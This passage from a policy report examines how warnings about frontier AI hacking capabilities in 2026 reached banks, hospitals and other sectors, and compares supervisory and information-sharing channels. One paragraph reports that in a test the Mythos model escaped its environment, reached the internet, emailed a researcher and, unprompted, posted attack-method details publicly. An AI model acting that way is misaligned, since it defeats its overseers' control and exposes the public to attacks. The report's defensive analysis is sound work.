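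Scrutiny seems to have increased in the autumn. In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cited six unnamed people who described tougher questioning in the US and Europe. The Fed and two other US regulators were asking banks whether they used Chinese AI technology, whether AI agents helped defend their systems and whether they could control those agents. The Bank of England and the ECB were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans.

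The reported American questions are mostly about banks' own use of AI, so the answers would not show a regulator how quickly a bank can fix a flaw that an outsider's AI has found. The European questions are closer to the original warning, and supervisors can test the answers by watching a bank restore a critical system from its backups.

### Small firms and their suppliers

A small bank often cannot patch a flaw until its software supplier sends a fix. It may not even know about the flaw, because it is in a component the supplier bought from someone else. Larger banks can share information, but this does not make the supplier's fix arrive sooner. Digital Watch's *Financial institutions increase cyber defences following AI security findings* reports that smaller institutions rely on intelligence from their larger peers, and after the Australian roundtables some of the more advanced firms arranged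 practical workshops for others.

Suppliers caused a third of the IT failures covered by the first annual report under the EU's financial IT law, according to Walker (2026), in *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*. Warren's letter cites a figure of 30% for suppliers' share of data breaches across all industries in 2025. The figures measure different things, since an IT failure need not involve an attacker, but in both cases a bank could have run its own systems well and still been affected. Warren also cites Federal Reserve research showing that nearly all major financial institutions use many of the same critical cloud and security services.

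Some British firms told the FCA that they now ask suppliers whether they use AI to look for flaws, how they check the results, when they will tell customers and whether they can fix flaws quickly. A big bank can put the answers into a contract, while a credit union with 40 staff will probably get a standard document from the supplier's website.

Small firms would have more influence if they approached a supplier together, but competition law can restrict this. APRA and ASIC told firms to apply for an exemption if their plans to coordinate or share commercially sensitive information could raise competition problems. An industry association could make one application for hundreds of members, who would otherwise each need a lawyer.

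Supervisors have the same difficulty with the largest technology companies. On 3 December, *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reported calls for the authorities to act on poor patching by big tech. EU financial authorities have some power over the suppliers they designate as critical, and pressing one of them to patch sooner could help thousands of firms, though it would not affect a small software company outside the scheme.

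### The cost of patching in a hurry

A week before the ECB published its stress test results in July 2024, CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted banks, airlines and hospitals around the world. No attacker was involved. The update was for security software, and many customers received it automatically, without a chance to test it first.

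More frequent patching creates more chances for this kind of accident. If, for illustration, one patch in a hundred causes an outage, a bank that installs four a month has about a 4% chance of at least one outage that month, and a bank that installs 20 has about an 18% chance, even if it tests each one just as carefully. If it skips tests to keep up, the risk is higher still. Neither the FCA nor the Australian regulators published a count of outages that followed faster patching, so nobody outside the firms can judge how common they have been.

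The FCA asked firms to consider whether they could speed up repairs "without creating operational instability". It listed possible sources of trouble, including patch testing, emergency changes and keeping important services running during the work. Firms can reduce the risk by installing a patch on a few machines first and keeping a quick way to remove it. Old systems make both harder, since a bank may have only one machine running a critical program and no spare for testing.

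A bank can also switch a service off on purpose to fix a security flaw. According to Crisanto and colleagues, the Institute of International Finance, which represents large financial firms, argues that supervisors should tolerate more planned downtime and treat it as a sign of responsible security rather than a failure. The institute's members would benefit from this leniency, but the argument is sound. Customers can plan around two hours without online banking on a Sunday night if the bank tells them on Friday. A bank that expects its supervisor to count those two hours against it is more likely to leave the flaw open until the next scheduled maintenance.

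## How well the channels suit frontier AI capabilities

None of the channels that carried the 2026 warnings was both quick and able to compel firms to act. FS-ISAC published its advice within 12 days but cannot check whether anyone followed it. The European Central Bank (ECB) can check, but it took three months to write.

The table rates four kinds of channel. "Mandatory alerts" refers to NERC's alerts, and "clearing houses" refers to Gold Eagle. The ratings are rough, and those for NERC are based on its May alert about data centres rather than on a warning about AI.

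| Test | Supervisory letters | Information-sharing centres | Mandatory alerts | Clearing houses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Fair: the main letters took 22 to 91 days | Strong in finance (12 days), fair in health (35 days) | Fair: NERC sends a finished alert within about an hour, but allowed 13 weeks for reports in May | Weak in 2026: Gold Eagle launched after 98 days |
| Specificity | Weak on what models can do, fair on what firms should do; no letter set a patching time | Fair: FS-ISAC gave rough patching times, but Health-ISAC's public summary gave no actions | Strong: the May alert had seven actions and 33 questions | Strong: each report concerns one flaw and should lead to a fix |
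| Reach | Strong among supervised firms, weak among their software suppliers | Fair: anyone can read the main warnings, but many small firms do not belong | Strong on the high-voltage grid, weak on local networks | Unproven: it serves every sector but has published no count of operators helped |
| Power to compel | Strong where examiners follow up | None: membership and reporting are voluntary | Fair: companies must reply but need not make repairs | None: firms can ignore it |
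| Technical understanding | Weak: supervisors relied on other people's tests | Fair: some members have used the models | Strong on grid equipment, unproven on AI | Strong on software flaws, less so on what the next model will do |
| Ability to carry secrets | Strong with one bank, weak with many, because a letter to thousands of firms will leak | Fair: members use sharing labels, which have no legal force | Fair: NERC can restrict an alert, but many companies still receive it | Fair: it has to hold secret flaws, which makes it a target |

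Supervisors cannot fix their weak technical understanding just by reading test scores. Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, report that Mythos Preview scored 100% on Cybench, a standard test of hacking skill, but a perfect score shows only that the test was too easy. On a harder test, which requires working attacks on the Firefox browser, the model scored 84%, against 15.2% for the previous leader. A supervisor needs someone on staff who knows which of these scores matter. Aldasoro and colleagues suggest that operators of critical financial systems help test new models before release, which would also produce people who understand both the model and the payments system.

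The ratings for reach apply to rich countries. Banks in poorer countries run much of the same software, but Adrian and colleagues point out that they often have fewer security staff, weaker supervision and small local suppliers that are slow to send patches. Their custom-built programs may give them some protection, because AI is less effective against unusual systems. A supervisor in a small economy can quickly copy a public letter from Hong Kong or Canada, but will find it much harder to build a staff of comparable examiners.

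A clearing house also cannot keep a flaw secret for long once a patch is released. The ESRB warns that attackers can use a frontier model to work backwards from a patch to the flaw it repairs, then attack anyone who has not installed the patch. A hospital that needs a month to install it may therefore be in more danger after its release than before.

### How much time firms had

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag behind the best closed models. Britain's AISI calls this lag a "preparation time" for defenders. When it ends, attackers can get similar abilities without the safeguards.

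In July, AISI estimated that open-weight models trail closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The estimate comes from two comparisons. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, did about as well on short tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. On AISI's simulated networks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5 from the previous November.

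If Mythos Preview's abilities spread at that pace, a downloadable equivalent would appear between 7 August and 7 November, 122 to 214 days after the announcement.

| Warning | Days after 7 April | Days left with a four-month lag | Days left with a seven-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| FS-ISAC advisory | 12 | 110 | 202 |
| Letter from APRA, Australia's prudential regulator | 23 | 99 | 191 |
| Health-ISAC bulletin | 35 | 87 | 179 |
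| UK joint statement | 38 | 84 | 176 |
| ECB letter | 91 | 31 | 123 |
| ECB deadline for plans | 207 | None; 85 days too late | 7 |

Verizon found in 2024 that firms took about 55 days to fix half of their listed flaws. A firm working at that speed had time to do so after any of the spring warnings, even with the shorter lag, but a eurozone bank that waited for the ECB's letter did not. A supervisor that assumes a four-month lag and wants to give firms 55 days has to write by day 67.

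Some authorities acted sooner than the dates of their published warnings suggest. Officials in Washington, Canada and Britain had all spoken privately to leading financial firms by day 5, and the largest eurozone banks probably also heard something from their supervisors well before July. Firms outside those conversations had only the published warnings.

Later evidence suggests that the lag for Mythos Preview was at most seven months. In July, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 still scored only 32.2% overall, while leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). These figures come from joint British and American testing, which included tasks where models had to turn a known flaw into a complete attack (NIST, 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*).

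Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was much better. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that the developer, Moonshot, planned to release the weights on 4 November, which was day 211 and four days after the ECB's deadline. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the model had matched Mythos 5, released in June, on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

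AISI compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5, the successor to April's Mythos Preview, and the gap between the two was just under five months. If Mythos 5 is at least as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, attackers could download the equivalent of Mythos Preview by day 211, and perhaps earlier.

Other estimates are similar. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from the research group Epoch AI, bases its figure on tests of GLM-5.3. Epoch AI puts the average gap in general ability since January at four months, so open-weight developers may find hacking slightly harder to match. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weight model on cyber at its release but "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. That judgement is about the difference in ability, which can be large even when it takes only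 a few months to close.

Some attackers did not have to wait for open weights, because OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on public sale on day 16, with filters that a determined user might get round. Price matters too, because a criminal may accept a weaker model if it lets them try hundreds of small firms for the price of a few attempts with a better one. A long attempt on one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which got less far.

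Open weights also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's test agent broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Crisanto and colleagues report that Hugging Face used AI to analyse more than 17,000 events in hours rather than days. Foreign banks could also keep using a model they had downloaded, whatever the US government decided about access to Anthropic's models.

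The slower channels do worst by this measure. At AISI's February rate, the length of cyber task a model can finish doubles every 4.7 months, so it grows by more than half during a 13-week reply period like NERC's. If the trend lasts, that length will double about four times between mid-2026 and 2028, the earliest IFP expects enforceable duties for data centres.

### When the dangerous capability is not hacking

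Some AI developers have warned that their models might help people make biological weapons. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help someone with basic scientific training make such weapons. OpenAI took similar precautions with its ChatGPT agent two months later.

A hospital can respond to such a warning only by reminding doctors which unusual symptoms to report, checking its protective equipment and making sure its laboratory knows where to send a suspicious sample. Laboratories can tighten control over who handles dangerous organisms. Companies that make DNA to order could probably do the most, by checking customers and sequences more carefully, but a warning sent through hospital channels would not reach them.

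In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) would be the natural agency to send a warning. Its Health Alert Network already reaches doctors, laboratories and local health departments. Together with the Department of Agriculture, it also inspects laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens, so it has some power to follow up. In England, the UK Health Security Agency would send the warning. Health-ISAC could pass it on, but its usual contacts are cyber security staff, who would have to find the right doctor.

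The CDC would have to publish even less than a bank supervisor does. If it named the step in making a pathogen that a model had made easier, no later patch could make that information harmless. It would need a confidential briefing for the laboratories and DNA companies that can act on the details, and a more general notice for everyone else. It would also depend on developers or government testers for evidence.

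Banks are better prepared for cloned voices and automated fraud, because criminals already use them and a warning can describe what to look for. In November 2024 the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network alerted banks to fraud with AI-generated media. It listed warning signs and asked banks to include a set phrase in reports of such cases. Banks must already report suspicious activity, so officials could count the cases without creating a new duty. Adrian and colleagues note that the Federal Reserve's 2025 cyber report also named AI-enabled fraud and deepfakes as emerging challenges.

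Those notices were closer to threat advisories. A true capability warning about fraud came from a developer in July 2025, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Federal Reserve conference that AI had defeated voiceprints, which some banks still accepted as proof of identity. This is a good model for other capability warnings because Altman named a control that no longer worked, so a bank could add another check without knowing anything secret about the AI.

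Fraud can also affect more than individual customers. Adrian and colleagues worry that fake news or impersonation could make investors sell at the same time in a market already under stress. Because securities regulators and stock exchanges can halt trading, they would be better senders of that warning than bank supervisors.

An AI agent that exceeds its instructions inside a bank is part of the bank's own systems, so the supervisor's existing powers cover it. Supervisors have already issued warnings, including APRA's April letter and the Canadian supervisor's bulletin on agentic AI. Crisanto and colleagues recommend that firms keep an inventory of their agents and require a person to approve high-impact actions. They also advise firms to assess the whole system, including the agent's tools and permissions, because an otherwise harmless model with a payments password may be more dangerous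 than a more capable model without one.

General advice does not cover misbehaviour by the particular model a bank uses. In a controlled test that Adrian and colleagues describe, Mythos escaped its test environment and reached the internet. It emailed a researcher and, without being instructed to, posted details of an attack method on public websites. A bank running that model as an agent would want to know the same day. The developer is best placed to warn its direct customers because it knows who they are. But it may not know who uses the model through another company's product, and nobody has a full list of people who downloaded an open-weight model, so supervisors and information-sharing centres would have to reach those users.

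### False alarms and developers' motives

A capability warning is false only if the model cannot do what the warning describes. Firms need the warning before attacks start, so months without a reported rise in attacks do not prove it wrong. A bank that spent heavily on security in April might have regretted it by October, because Britain's cyber agency reported a marked rise in attacks using AI only in late November.

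By that standard the Mythos warning was sound. AISI tested the model independently, and software makers treated the flaws as real. Monthly security fixes in Firefox rose sixfold after the announcement, according to Aldasoro and colleagues. The number of critical flaws published worldwide rose from about 10 a day in 2022–25 to almost 20 a day between 1 April and 18 May. Aldasoro and colleagues caution that such counts also reflect growth in the software industry and in security research, so the whole increase cannot be attributed to Mythos.

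Mythos Preview beat both of AISI's earlier trend estimates, which is evidence against critics who thought the announcement exaggerated how unusual the model was. American Banker reported that one of them, the technology investor Ramez Naam, called it a "relatively normal LLM release" in line with the existing trend. Naam was right that other developers were close behind, which gave banks more reason to prepare.

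Crisanto and colleagues also mention accusations that Anthropic was spreading fear to draw attention to its products. They cite a count in which Anthropic reportedly used the word "risk" 336 times in 2026 and OpenAI 30 times. The count is weak evidence of a motive, because a company will also use the word more if it worries more about risk or publishes longer documents. Anthropic did give up public sales of its best model for nine weeks, although calling a model too dangerous to release also attracts publicity.

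Others who warn banks also have something to sell. Crisanto and colleagues note that CrowdStrike, a security company, predicted that people would find more flaws in six months than in the previous 30 years. Altman was right about voiceprints, but he could gain if banks gave them up, because he co-founded a company that helps people prove online that they are human. A supervisor should care less about why someone gave a warning than about whether anyone independent has checked it. AISI had checked the warning about Mythos Preview before any of the main letters went out.

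Sending too many accurate warnings could do as much harm as sending a false one. Between 7 April and 17 November, Anthropic and OpenAI announced or released models or model families with notable cyber abilities eight times. A supervisor that wrote to its firms each time would have sent a letter every four weeks on average, and the firms' security chiefs would soon have stopped taking the letters to their boards. Supervisors could save letters for when an independent test shows that a model can defeat a protection firms rely on. They could also state what evidence would lead them to withdraw a warning, which would make later warnings more credible.

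### Other ways to send a warning

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien et al., 2024) proposed a system for this problem almost two years before Mythos Preview. Developers and others who discover a capability that could seriously threaten public safety, or help protect it, would report it to a central US coordinator. Some reports could be voluntary and others compulsory. The coordinator would pass the important ones to "defenders", the agencies and companies able to analyse the capability and respond.

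Gold Eagle resembles O'Brien and colleagues' plan but collects software flaws. It has no obvious place for a report that a model can now disrupt a simulated power plant or help to make a pathogen. The main difficulty with the plan is that its coordinator would need enough experts to recognise an important report quickly. If it were short of staff, like the centre that handles many of Gold Eagle's reports, warnings would be delayed. The coordinator would also have to include bank supervisors and health authorities among its defenders, or the warnings might never leave the security agencies. Even then, a foreign supervisor would have no right to receive them.

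An information-sharing centre for AI, which the White House's AI Action Plan called for in July 2025, would rely more on companies. Leading developers already belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members agreed that year to share information about threats and worrying capabilities. But developers are reluctant to tell rivals what an unreleased model can do. Hospitals also struggle to read the bulletins they already get. An AI centre would be most useful if it sent its warnings to FS-ISAC, E-ISAC and Health-ISAC, which could rewrite them for their members.

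Aldasoro and colleagues suggest that sharing arrangements in general may need to become faster and more reciprocal, with better legal protection, common definitions and secure channels. Reciprocity will be the hardest of these to achieve, because a rural hospital has little to offer an AI company in return.

If the law required developers to notify sector authorities, warnings would depend less on goodwill. Such a requirement would have helped the ECB in April, when its supervisors knew little about Mythos. But lawmakers would have to choose which test result triggers a notice, and a developer could avoid the trigger by testing its model less thoroughly. Sending the notice to dozens of authorities would also increase the chance of a leak. One body in each country could instead receive it and pass it on within a day.

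The duty would be hardest to enforce against foreign developers of open-weight models, which matter most once the preparation time runs out. The Next Web reported that even the White House's voluntary reviews did not cover open-source models in August. Authorities can still download and test those models. Crisanto and colleagues report that the European Commission plans its own capacity to evaluate models, including for cyber security, in 2027. The Bank of England's governor has called for more international coordination on testing before release.

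Developers could also warn firms directly, which is the fastest method. Many people at the Australian roundtables got their warning from Anthropic's blog post. Jake Scheetz of the security firm NetSPI told American Banker that Project Glasswing was a rare case of a capability reaching defenders well ahead of attackers. But Anthropic chose the defenders, and most banks and hospitals were not among them. Firms may also mistake a warning for a sales pitch when it comes from a company selling the remedy.

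Early notice can also be worth money. Aldasoro and colleagues found that the shares of several cyber security companies fell sharply when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. A bank that knew beforehand would have had to keep the news from its own traders. Supervisors handle market-sensitive information every day, so they could bring a developer's engineers together with banks' security chiefs under existing confidentiality rules. Most hospitals and small utilities have no supervisor who could call such a meeting, so someone else would have to host it.
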